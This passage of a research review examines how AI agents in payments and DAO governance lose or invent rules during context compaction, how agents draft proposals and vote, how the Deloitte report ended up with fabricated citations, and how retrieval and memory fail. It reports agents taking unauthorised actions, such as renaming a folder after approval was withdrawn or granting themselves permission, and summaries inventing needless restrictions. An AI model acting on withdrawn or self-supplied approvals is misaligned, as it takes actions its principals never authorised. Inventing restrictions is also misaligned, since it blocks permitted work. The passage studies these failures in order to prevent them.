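Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in the other study. Different models wrote the summaries, and real constraints are usually about the current task, whereas many of Wang's were unrelated to the surrounding text. The summaries lost only 6% of the largest group of constraints, which described features to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An instruction such as "Ask me before paying" is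 of the kind that summaries lose most often.

Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not improve scores, even though the summary included the file's location. The test measured only how well the agents did the work, so such a file might still help them follow rules, but only if they had a reason to open it.

### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also add a rule or an approval. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared summaries by two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In the main count, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's included a restriction that did not exist, while 0.1% and 1.3% included an approval that did not exist or no longer applied. The true rates may be higher, because readers checked only the summaries that a program had flagged.

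A false approval is more dangerous than a false restriction, which only makes an agent ask for permission it does not need. In one case, a man named Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary recorded the approval but left out the withdrawal, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any run.

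Across two sets of such cases, removing the false approvals cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Agents that had the full history took no unauthorised actions in 120 runs. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. In an accounts department, the same error would let an agent pay an invoice after the manager had changed her mind.

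Chu reduced false restrictions by replacing a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. But if a firm leaves some required approvals to unwritten custom, the new sentence could discourage an agent from asking for them.

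### Keeping rules separate from the summary

The most effective remedy in these studies is to store the rules where the summariser cannot change them. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that a harness typically sends with every request and does not summarise. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Yue's instruction was also in a user's message, because she gave it in a chat.

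Chen had the harness store a copy of each rule that arrived during a session and insert it word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to 0% in all seven models. In a separate test on three models, the agents did not become overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the ordinary history.

Wang and colleagues built a tool that both finds and stores the rules. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message from the user and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. To test whether agents followed the rules, the researchers gave them a choice between two responses, one of which broke the rule. Agents chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than with no rule, and 93% to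 96% of the time with the list attached.

Agents with the full history chose correctly only 59% to 71% of the time. The list worked better than keeping everything, probably because it put the rule right before the decision instead of 100,000 tokens earlier. A larger context window would have kept the rule but not moved it closer to the decision.

Chen's method left no violations, while the simple reminder in the inbox experiment left 13 in 100 sessions. Several differences between the tests could account for this:

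- Chen's agents made one decision, immediately after seeing the rule. The inbox agent could go on for hundreds of turns after a single reminder.
- A $100 limit requires only a comparison of two numbers. To obey "don't act until I tell you to", an agent has to judge whether the user has given permission, and at least one agent supplied the permission itself.
- The inbox summary could still describe the task as deleting mail, which contradicted the reminder.
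- The inbox experiment used one open model, and Chen's seven were different ones.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The list-building tool's task was also harder than that of Chen's harness, because it had to extract rules from up to several hundred user messages, whereas each of Chen's sessions contained one clearly stated policy. The tool did worst on rules about what an agent may do, the kind that governs payments, missing about 12% of them.

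*Ghost in the Context* (2026) supports the simple approach of repeating the exact rules and checking each action against them before it runs. The paper's more elaborate system for preserving rules showed no measured advantage over this. The remaining difficulty was judgement, such as deciding whether an approval covered the record in question, which repeating the rule cannot settle. Repetition also cannot make the model obey, so a firm may also want to enforce a spending limit outside the model.

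Stored rules can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues' tool adds new rules and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing old ones. If a manager raises an approval limit from $5,000 to $10,000, the list could contain both limits. Joshi's design rule is to reload standing rules from their original source after each summary. If that source is a file the manager edits, the agent gets the current limit every time. But the file will not contain instructions given only in a chat, so the harness also needs a way to save those.

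OpenClaw's newer default, as reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), protects some text but has no specific protection for rules. It keeps the first prompt and the latest turn word for word, lists the task first in the summary's section on the user's pending requests, and restores up to 12 exact identifiers that the summary omitted. The last step could preserve an account number given in a recent message. An instruction given midway through a long session, as Yue's was, still survives only if the summariser includes it.

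## Votes, treasuries and official reports

Programs control a DAO's funds and can pay out as soon as a vote passes, so a mistake in a proposal can become an irreversible payment without anyone separately approving the transfer. Government departments move more slowly, and a person normally signs off a report before anyone acts on it, but invented facts have still got through.

### From proposal to payment

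*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages of a DAO decision. The last column of the table gives examples of how an error could enter at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | How an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A member writes a proposal. For a vote on the blockchain, the member also attaches a payload, the coded instructions that will run if the proposal passes. | An agent drafting the text invents a price or a recipient's address. |
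| Discussion | Members debate the proposal on a public forum. | An agent's summary leaves out an objection or a condition. |
| Vote | Members vote, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. The proposal needs enough participation and enough support. | A voting agent has lost its owner's instructions. |
| Waiting period | Some DAOs give members time to object or leave before the decision is final. | The treasury's balance changes and nobody checks it again. |
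| Execution | A program runs the payload, or trusted members make the payment. | The payload does something different from the text. |

Suppose members agree on the forum to pay an auditor 50,000 tokens, half of them after the work is done. An agent drafts the proposal from a summary that omits this condition, so the payload sends the full amount at once. Anyone who remembers the discussion can object before the vote closes. After that, the payment can be stopped only if the DAO has a waiting period and its rules let someone cancel during it.

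*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) explains that most DAOs vote on outside platforms such as Snapshot because voting on the blockchain is expensive. Trusted members then typically carry out the result. This gives many DAOs one more safeguard, because these members can hold back a payment if they notice that it doesn't match the discussion.

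Voters may not catch an error in a proposal. Balietti and colleagues studied 127,281 Snapshot proposals and found that the option the proposal's author voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. About a third of this advantage came from the author's own tokens and the rest from other voters. These are correlations, and authors may avoid proposing things that would fail. But if members tend to follow the author, an agent's mistake in a respected member's proposal could pass with little scrutiny.

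### Agents voting on past proposals

Capponi and colleagues tested how an agent would have voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, had to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth. It cast no real votes and moved no money. Its tools supplied four kinds of information:

- the proposal's text and options, and similar earlier proposals
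- forum comments, with an estimate of how favourable they were
- the votes cast so far and how the lead had changed
- the price of the DAO's token and the value of the assets deposited with it, within three days either side of the vote

The agent's choice matched the actual outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter who took part in at least five votes. The size of this lead depends heavily on how one averages the human voters. When measured by the average share of voting power that agreed with the choice, the agent scored 91.2% and humans 90.8%.

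Agreement also varied greatly with the type of proposal.

| Type of proposal | Number | Human agreement | Agent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Yes or no, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Three quarters of the proposals are in the first row, so they dominate the overall score. An agent that voted for every proposed change would produce much the same pattern if nearly all such proposals passed.

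### What agreement shows

If 90% of proposals pass, a voter that always votes yes agrees with the outcome 90% of the time without reading them. Capponi and colleagues do not report how such a voter would have scored on their data, so it is impossible to say how much of the 92.5% reflects judgement. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, which suggests most votes were easy to predict. Earlier studies that Balietti and colleagues cite found that 75% to 90% of proposals passed on three other DAO platforms.

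Capponi and colleagues checked whether easy votes explained their result. On 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the outcome only 54% of the time. They conclude that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters on these proposals, but they give no figure for human voters on them.

In a test without the running tally or the forum discussion, the agent still matched 91.7% of outcomes, so copying the tally explains little of its score. Access to both changed its choice on 134 proposals, for a net gain of about 26 matches.

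Some of the agent's answers may also have come from GPT-4o mini's training data, since DAO votes are public. The researchers gave the agent only forum comments posted before voting closed, which limits hindsight from the tools but not from training. They did not test the agent separately on votes held after its training data ended. They also do not make clear whether it had access to prices from the days after each vote.

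A matching vote also doesn't show that the agent's reasons were true. The agent wrote a justification for every choice, but Capponi and colleagues did not check these for invented facts. An agent could support a grant because of a partnership that doesn't exist and still agree with the majority. The agent would also score lower for opposing a proposal that the majority wrongly approved, even though preventing such mistakes is a good reason to add another voter.

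The study looked at what happened to the market and did not check the reasons. In three of the four groups of proposals, the token's price rose after 46% to 52% of the agent's choices and 46% to 48% of the actual outcomes. In the smallest group, the figures were 32% and 47%. The agent chose the actual outcome more than nine times out of ten, so the two sets of figures mostly describe the same decisions. Capponi and colleagues nevertheless take their similarity as evidence that the agent's votes were economically sound.

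In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) asked three OpenAI models to judge 102 past proposals from PowerDAO, which had accepted 70 and rejected 32. Each model scored "yes" and "no" against a fixed list of criteria, and the option with the higher weighted total won. They then calculated a penalty for each model, adding 10 points for approving a proposal that the DAO had rejected and 1 point for rejecting one it had accepted. The last two rows below use the paper's figures to calculate the same penalty for simple baselines that ignore the proposal.

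| Voter | Agreement with the DAO | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 67% | 20 | 14 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 8 | 38 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 3 | 46 | 76 |
| Always yes | 69% | 32 | 0 | 320 |
| Always no | 31% | 0 | 70 | 70 |

A model would get the best agreement with the DAO by approving every proposal and the lowest cost by rejecting them all. GPT-5 did get some information from the proposals, since it approved 34% of those the DAO had accepted and only 9% of those the DAO had rejected. That could make it useful for flagging doubtful proposals, but neither its agreement score nor its cost score is evidence that it should have a vote. "Wrongly" here means only that the model disagreed with the DAO, which may itself have been wrong.

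### Turning a proposal into instructions

A good decision can still lead to a bad payment if the payload is wrong. Ao, Liu and Zhang (2025) built a system, described in *AgentDAO*, that turns a plain-language request into a payload so that members without programming skills can make proposals. One Compound proposal they describe needed at least ten internal calls between programs, and they warn that an error in a single bit could cost money.

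AgentDAO works in three steps:

1. A group of agents identifies what the user wants, such as raising the limit on a certain kind of collateral to 5,000, and labels each part of the request.
2. Another agent finds similar past examples and writes the request as a short program in DAOLang, a language that Ao and colleagues designed for the purpose.
3. Software checks the program and converts it into a payload, then runs it on a simulated blockchain to see whether the effect matches the request. If it finds an error, the second step starts again.

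DAOLang gives some protection against invented facts. For common actions, the model writes the name of a lending service and the software looks up its address in a fixed list, so the model does not have to produce a long string of arbitrary characters. The model can still choose the wrong name or amount.

Ao and colleagues measured errors by having AgentDAO, running on GPT-4o, rebuild the payloads of 155 proposals that Compound, a lending service, had executed in 2023 and 2024. With the best setting, 139 payloads (89.7%) passed, of which 102 were identical to the originals and 37 were different but had exactly the same effect on the blockchain. Of the rest, four had only a similar effect and twelve were wrong or unusable.

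The last group combines two very different failures. If the system produces no valid payload, the user knows it has failed, but a valid payload that does the wrong thing could reach a vote. The four near misses may be even harder to spot, because their effects resemble the intended ones. Ao and colleagues do not say how many of the sixteen failures the simulation flagged, and a DAO would need to know this before relying on the simulation.

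The surrounding software mattered more than the model. Without examples to copy, the same system passed 7% of proposals, and without the component that writes DAOLang it passed 12%. Most failures came from ambiguous requests or from actions that DAOLang cannot express. When a request is ambiguous, asking the user would be safer than trying again, because the simulation compares the effect with the agent's reading of the request, and that reading may be wrong.

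Voters face the same problem, since they usually read a proposal's description, while the blockchain executes its payload. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes AI systems that look for proposals whose payload differs significantly from their description. This is a promising use for an agent, because a false alarm wastes only some of a reviewer's time.

### The Deloitte Australia report

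In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of penalties for welfare recipients, and the software behind it. The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court case. Deloitte's staff chose what to give the AI tools and the firm issued the report, so this was AI-assisted advice rather than the work of an autonomous agent.

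A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*. The journalist's questions appear in correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. They list two books that the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. The report cited one of them on five pages. It also gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney.

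Emails also released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) contain a second set of questions, about a 2019 case on unlawful welfare debts. The report quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name was Davies, the orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quotation does not appear in them. The case number in the report belongs to an unrelated migration case.

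Deloitte said in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025) that the errors arose when its staff used AI tools to shorten an existing summary of the court case, and to complete and format the citations from a full list of sources. If this account is right, the model introduced false references even though the correct list was in its input, so retrieving more documents would not have prevented the errors. Both tasks looked like routine editing, which may have made a careful check seem unnecessary.

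Deloitte said in its letter that its staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. The department had also checked the footnotes before publication. Its email of July 1 lists twelve problems, all involving broken links or page numbers. This kind of check cannot find an invented book that has no link. After the journalist's questions, the department looked up the references one by one and marked those it was "unable to find". The same search before publication would have exposed the invented books.

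Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the corrected version deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. In Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, Christopher Rudge, the academic who found the errors, disagreed. He argued that the replaced references cast doubt on the claims they were meant to support. The review also drew on interviews and an analysis of the system's code, so its recommendations may still be sound. But readers of the first version could not tell which claims had real evidence behind them.

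The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. The Finance Department confirmed the refund to the Senate, according to an Australian Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte (2025) apologised that October and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department had to publish further corrections in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page.

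A department can correct a report and recover part of the fee, which makes this case easier to repair than a treasury payment. Decisions that officials made relying on the faulty version are harder to undo.

### Advice or delegated votes

The case for using AI in governance starts with how few people vote. Turnout in DAOs often falls well below 10% of eligible members, according to Capponi and colleagues. In *The mission*, Event Horizon blames the workload. Its users told the project they cared about decisions but lacked time to read proposals, follow forum arguments, attend calls and explain their votes.

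An advisory agent can reduce that work by summarising the proposal and pointing out its risks, while the member still decides. A member then has to believe a false statement before it affects the vote, and other members can challenge it. Claims are quicker to check if the agent links each one to the original text. But Deloitte's reviewers missed false citations in a report they were responsible for, and an unpaid DAO member is unlikely to check more carefully. If many members use the same agent, they may all repeat its mistakes.

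Delegating the vote itself helps people who would not read even a summary. Event Horizon, which pools voting power for people with few tokens, designed an agent to do this. Its *Event Horizon Updates* says that a member states some general aims and the agent represents them "until told otherwise", reporting how it has voted. BeTrueCore, in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed similar personal agents in February 2026, which would learn from their users' past actions. An agent could also apply its owner's wishes more consistently than a busy person who votes occasionally.

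When a member tells an agent to follow their aims "until told otherwise", those aims become a standing rule, which compaction could drop between one proposal and the next. An agent that learns from past votes may instead keep following a preference that its owner has abandoned.

*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) adds that agents confined to one DAO may miss changes in the wider economy, and so may owners who trust them too much. Outsiders can also manipulate an agent even when its aims match its owner's perfectly. BeTrueCore prefers that people keep the vote and that ballots stay secret, though it is promoting its own voting system.

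In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose having agents write the operating rules, ordinary software execute them, and humans hold the agents' owners responsible. Agents cannot change the basic rules that humans set at the start, which would keep those rules safe from compaction. However, later penalties would not recover a payment.

The case for using agents only as advisers is stronger for votes that release money, because a person can catch the agent's error before an irreversible payment. Delegating the vote to an agent is easier to defend when a later vote can reverse the decision, especially if the agent abstains when its instructions don't cover the proposal.

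### Little evidence from live agents

There is almost no evidence on how voting agents perform over months of real decisions. The tests by Capponi and colleagues and by Jansen and Verdot used separate past votes, and AgentDAO rebuilt separate past payloads. None of these tests required an agent to remember an owner's instructions from one proposal to the next. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of AI agents and blockchains, found only isolated studies of AI in governance.

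Event Horizon could have helped fill the gap. The DAO that governs Arbitrum, a blockchain network, had lent the project the voting power of 7 million tokens to bring more people into its decisions. When the project turned to AI agents, members debated whether to cut the loan to 100,000 tokens or end it. Curia voted to end it, regardless of how well the agents voted, because the DAO had never approved the change of purpose (*Curia Delegate Communication Thread*).

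The project's published figures are not enough to answer that question either. Shreves writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that Event Horizon deployed more than 200 agents, which handled over $204 million in votes. In its own update, Event Horizon attributes $204 million to its community and gives an average of 15.2 voters on recent proposals, so the total may mostly reflect human votes. The figure is a running total of voting power across many proposals, not money spent.

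Event Horizon also published summaries of the reasons behind its votes. For one proposal to fund community events, *Event Horizon Delegate Communication Thread* grouped 78 supporting votes under a single argument about helping new projects. Such a summary lets other members challenge the argument, but it does not show whether each vote followed its owner's instructions.

A useful trial would keep each owner's original instructions and record what was in the agent's context window at every vote. Owners could then say how they would have voted in a sample of those votes before seeing the agent's choices. Comparing early votes with those cast months later would show whether the agents drift from their instructions. A small delegation, such as the 100,000 tokens suggested for Arbitrum, would be enough and would rarely decide an outcome.

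## Retrieval tested on financial documents

The usual remedy for a missing or invented fact is retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the context window before the model answers or acts. This suits finance and governance because the correct figure is normally on file. But the file may also hold older versions of that figure, and an answer based on one of them will be wrong even though its source is genuine.

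### How retrieval works

Suppose an agent needs the late-payment fee in a supplier's contract, and the firm keeps its contracts as scanned files. A typical system goes through six steps, each of which can fail:

1. Software turns each scan into text, a step called parsing. It may misread a digit or shift a column in a table.
2. It splits the text into passages. A split in the middle of a table can separate the numbers from their headings.
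3. It searches the passages. A keyword search looks for the same words, so it can miss a contract that calls the fee a surcharge. A vector search looks for similar meaning, so it can return the equivalent clause from another supplier's contract.
4. It ranks the results and keeps the top few. The right passage may fall just below the cut-off, or last year's contract may rank above the current one.
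5. The harness inserts the chosen passages into the context window. If it leaves out their dates, the model may be unable to tell which is newer.
6. The model answers and names its sources. It may still read the wrong row, make a mistake in the arithmetic or cite a passage that doesn't support the answer.

An agent can search again with different words if the first results look poor. It can also skip the prepared passages and search the files directly with the same commands a programmer would use.

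### OfficeQA Pro

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins, which contain 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Many of the older issues are scans. In one of the 133 questions, the agent must make a straight-line forecast of the interest on the federal debt in 1968 from the previous seven years, then calculate the difference between the forecast and the actual figure. In the main results, an answer counts only if it is exactly right.

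| What the model had | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training only | 2.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Web search | 3.0% | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| All the bulletins, as PDFs | 48.1% | 36.1% | 18.1% |
| All the bulletins, already parsed | 54.1% | 56.4% | 29.3% |
| Only the pages needed, as PDFs | 60.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% |
| Only the pages needed, already parsed | 66.9% | 65.4% | 46.6% |

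In the first two rows, the models had to answer in a single reply. In the others, they worked as agents with web access and tools for searching files and running code. The web search row understates how much web search could help, because Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of room before giving a final answer in about 80% of cases.

Access to the bulletins made by far the largest difference. Better parsing added another 6 to 20 percentage points. Databricks, which created the benchmark, also sells the parser that produced these gains, and found that it performed well ahead of two competitors. The size of that lead needs an independent test, but the agents clearly had trouble reading the original files. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues put the failure rate from parsing errors at 40% to 50% for agents using the PDFs. The better parser prevented only some of these failures, since it also misread some numbers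 and shifted some rows.

The two stronger agents had more trouble using the right page than finding it. With parsed text, giving GPT-5.4 only the pages it needed raised its accuracy by 9 points, but it still got 35% of the questions wrong. That gain may overstate how much poor searching lowered accuracy, because choosing the right pages for the model also settles which version of a figure to use. The leading models' failures in APEX-Accounting followed a similar pattern.

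Accuracy also depends on how the system splits the documents. In a separate test, the researchers cut the bulletins into passages of 1,024 tokens and gave agents a vector search instead of direct file search. Accuracy fell by an average of 27% relative to the earlier scores, because agents often found a piece of a table without its headings. Adding the bulletin's date, the page header and the table's title to each passage recovered much of the loss. A system for invoices could add the supplier's name and the invoice date in the same way.

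People found the task hard too. Three annotators who already knew the bulletins answered 30 questions from a larger set that included easier ones. Using the full collection of PDFs, they got 34.6% right, while the three agents averaged 50.0% and took about half as long. So the agents' low scores don't show that a firm would do better with a person searching the same archive, though the annotators weren't experts in federal accounts.

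### Financial question answering since 2023

FinanceBench, from 2023, was an early benchmark for retrieval from financial documents. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the benchmark's public version has 150 questions about 84 company filings, which average 143 pages, and that each question is based on a single document. GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026).

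That figure is out of date, because current agents do better on harder questions. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a second Treasury collection that goes back to 1793, with 90 questions that need an average of 6.7 documents each. Four leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% in their makers' own harnesses and 52.8% in one that Databricks sells. The winning team in a competition on the same questions reached 63.3%.

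*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten agents on scans from that second collection. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, 64.8% of attempts, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 60.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest, 16.7%. When the agents failed, they usually gave a wrong number rather than no number, most often because of a misread digit.

In one task the correct balance was $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 before the last comma was faint and looked like a 6. Eleven of 30 attempts got it right, and 16 gave the figure with the 6. The page had enough information to settle the matter, since it also listed the receipts and withdrawals:

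9,010,689,947.62 − 2,331,391,540.17 = 6,679,298,407.45

The misreading changes the balance by only $2,000, but the same mistake in a supplier's account number could send a whole payment to the wrong account, and subtraction could not catch it. Running the agent again would often not help, because in 72 combinations of agent and task, the agent gave the same wrong number in all three attempts. Relying on another model to check the answer would not be safe either, because a model judge passed 32 wrong answers even though it had the answer key.

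Agents also pick figures that are correct but answer a slightly different question, such as a figure based on another definition of the same statistic. Checking only that each number appears in the source would not catch these errors. *NumTrace* (2026) traced the numbers in financial agents' answers back to their sources. For an agent running on Claude, 99.0% of 1,454 checked figures passed a test of the value itself, but 6.2% were real figures that answered the wrong question. That share rose to 18.2% for questions about the quarterly filings in which large investors list their holdings. Across the agents tested, most of these errors involved the wrong concept, and another 13% involved the wrong period.

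### A correct source with an outdated figure

The Treasury often publishes a preliminary figure and revises it in a later bulletin. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues give an example from a table of liabilities to foreigners. The September 2013 bulletin gave figures for March, May and June of that year, and the December issue revised all three.

If an agent asked for the June figure stops at the September issue, it will give a number that the Treasury has since replaced. The agent can cite the issue, page and row, and a reader who looks them up will find the same number. This error is harder to catch than the invented books in Deloitte's report, because a reviewer has to search for a later document that changed the figure.

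Agents tested on OfficeQA Pro were instructed to use the most recent version of a figure and not to rely on the first match, but they frequently stopped at the first plausible number. When the researchers tried to force a check for revisions, the agents often kept searching until the results filled the context window. They then lost track of numbers they had already confirmed and resorted to approximations when they ran out of steps.

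The benchmark's official answers may contain the same mistake. In *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA*, Bozhinov reports that later bulletins revised the figures behind 15 of the 133 answers, in some cases more than ten years afterwards. If he is right, some agents lost points for finding the newer figure. His company, Parsewise, has an interest in the result because it sells a document system whose score rises from 58.65% to 69.92% if the 15 corrections stand. Databricks had not yet confirmed them.

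Vector search is poorly suited to this problem because two versions of a document mean almost the same thing. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit matches both versions about equally well, so either may rank first. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary retrieval systems that had to give an answer gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time.

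*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that an outdated passage could make a model give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any documents. Using dates during retrieval, before the model answered, reduced these errors when the dates were reliable. But a date alone doesn't show whether a document is still valid, since a contract signed two years ago may still be in force when last month's price list is out of date.

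### When the passages are not enough

When retrieval finds nothing that answers the question, the agent should say so, but relevant-looking text can make an answer seem better supported than it is. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) separated cases in which the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question from those in which it did not. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Partial information sometimes helped models reach correct answers that they missed without it, so a rule to abstain whenever the text is incomplete would also prevent some correct answers.

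Studies from 2026 broadly agree, but the type of gap matters:

- *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that most models abstained properly when a passage was visibly cut short. They were more likely to invent an answer when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to cover it. Some also refused questions that the text did answer.
- *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages and told them to answer or abstain. In one condition none of the passages contained the answer. In another, the researchers had replaced the correct answer in a good passage with a plausible wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that an instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.
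- The same review cites a benchmark by Zhang and Wu in which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

The last two results matter most for agents that handle money. An outdated price list looks just like a good passage with a wrong number in it, and a folder with both the old and new lists contains conflicting evidence. An instruction such as "say if you can't find it" may therefore fail when an invoice is outdated, even if it works when one is missing. The evidence on misleading passages comes from small models, so frontier models may perform better.

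The Treasury benchmarks don't show whether current agents abstain when they should. OfficeQA Pro's instructions said that agents must always provide an answer and that a reply without one would fail. TreasuryQA Bench also required a final answer and gave no credit for abstaining. An agent in an accounts department should have instructions that reward abstaining when it lacks a reliable answer.

Training models to abstain has so far reduced correct answers as well as wrong ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two small models trained to answer only from retrieved documents. After training, accuracy over all questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the other. Some of that fall is due to the scoring, which also accepted answers from a model's general knowledge, and a firm that wants account numbers only from its own records would welcome some of the extra refusals.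 But on the questions they answered, the models were about as accurate as before (52% and 57%). The training reduced wrong answers by making the models answer less often, without making them better at telling which answers were safe.

### Searching documents and querying a system of record

A similarity search returns the passages that most resemble the question. If an agent searches a firm's files for "current bank balance", it may get last month's statement, an email that mentions the balance and a budget with a forecast of it. All three are relevant, but none gives the current balance. A query to the bank's ledger specifies an account and a field, and returns the value the bank holds at that moment. If the account doesn't exist, the query returns an error or nothing, whereas a similarity search normally still returns the closest passages it has.

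Some systems make document search more like a database query. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as a supplier, its payment terms and "30 days". When a new document gives "60 days", a fixed rule marks the old value as retired. This cut the rate of outdated answers to about zero. The rule works only if the new document reaches the system and the software recognises that both documents concern the same supplier and the same terms. A bank's ledger doesn't depend on these steps to keep balances current, because the payment itself changes the record.

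Queries can go wrong as well. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a test of agents doing investment research, sorts their errors into 20 types, including filtering by the wrong dates, misinterpreting a table or field, and joining tables incorrectly. An agent paying bills could ask for the balance at the end of the month instead of today's, or overlook payments that the bank has accepted but not yet deducted. A firm can reduce this risk by having a programmer write the few queries that matter and test them once. The agent then calls a tool that returns the available balance, without having to choose a date or field.

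For many questions, no such record exists. A DAO's treasury balance is on the blockchain, but an agent has to search a forum for the reasons members gave for rejecting a grant. When an agent has to search like this, it should give the date of each source and look for later ones before relying on it.

### Which wrong payments retrieval can prevent

Retrieval deals better with a missing fact, such as an earlier payment of the same invoice, than with the other three causes of a wrong payment. But the agent has to search every time, even when nothing seems to be missing. Lobstar Wilde, for example, still had access to its old conversations when it gave its tokens away.

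Retrieval also makes invented facts less likely, because a model given the supplier's record can read the account number instead of guessing it. The protection is weaker when the record is a poor scan or the search finds only a similar record. Copying the number from a database of approved suppliers avoids both problems.

Document search can make an outdated number look credible by attaching a real source to it. Searching the agent's own notes carries the same risk, since they may hold several versions of one fact. The agent should query the system of record for balances, approval limits and payment details just before it pays.

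Retrieval does little to recover a lost rule if the agent decides when to search, because an agent that has lost the rule has no reason to look for it. If the harness instead inserts the rule before every payment, search quality hardly matters.

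## Notes and memory that outlast a session

An agent learns facts that document search can't find because nobody files them, such as which supplier delivers late or what the owner said about a refund. To carry these facts into the next session, it needs persistent memory, meaning notes or records outside the context window. The Lobstar Wilde crash showed what can happen when a fact never reaches the notes. But a note can also become outdated, and the agent may then be worse off than if it had no note.

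### Five operations

Persistent memory involves five operations: deciding what to write, storing it, retrieving it, updating it and deleting it. For example, an agent that pays a firm's bills reads a bank balance of $5,000 on Monday and notes it. On Tuesday it pays a printing company $3,000, which leaves $2,000. On Wednesday, in a new session, the owner asks for $4,000 worth of laptops if the firm can afford them. The agent consults its notes, and a fault in any of the five operations can lead it to place the order.

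| Operation | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to write | The agent notes Monday's balance but not Tuesday's payment, which seemed routine. |
| Storing | The agent writes "$5,000 before paying the printer $3,000". The memory software shortens this to "balance $5,000". |
| Finding | The notes contain both the balance and the payment, but a search for "balance" returns only the balance. |
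| Updating | The payment goes through and the agent leaves "balance $5,000" as it was. |
| Deleting | The agent adds "balance $2,000" and keeps the old note. On Wednesday it finds both and uses the wrong one. |

The bank's ledger shows the correct $2,000 in all five cases.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works in *Always-On Agents* and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or removing it. Attackers can also tamper with stored memories, as researchers at Princeton University showed with agents that manage cryptocurrency.

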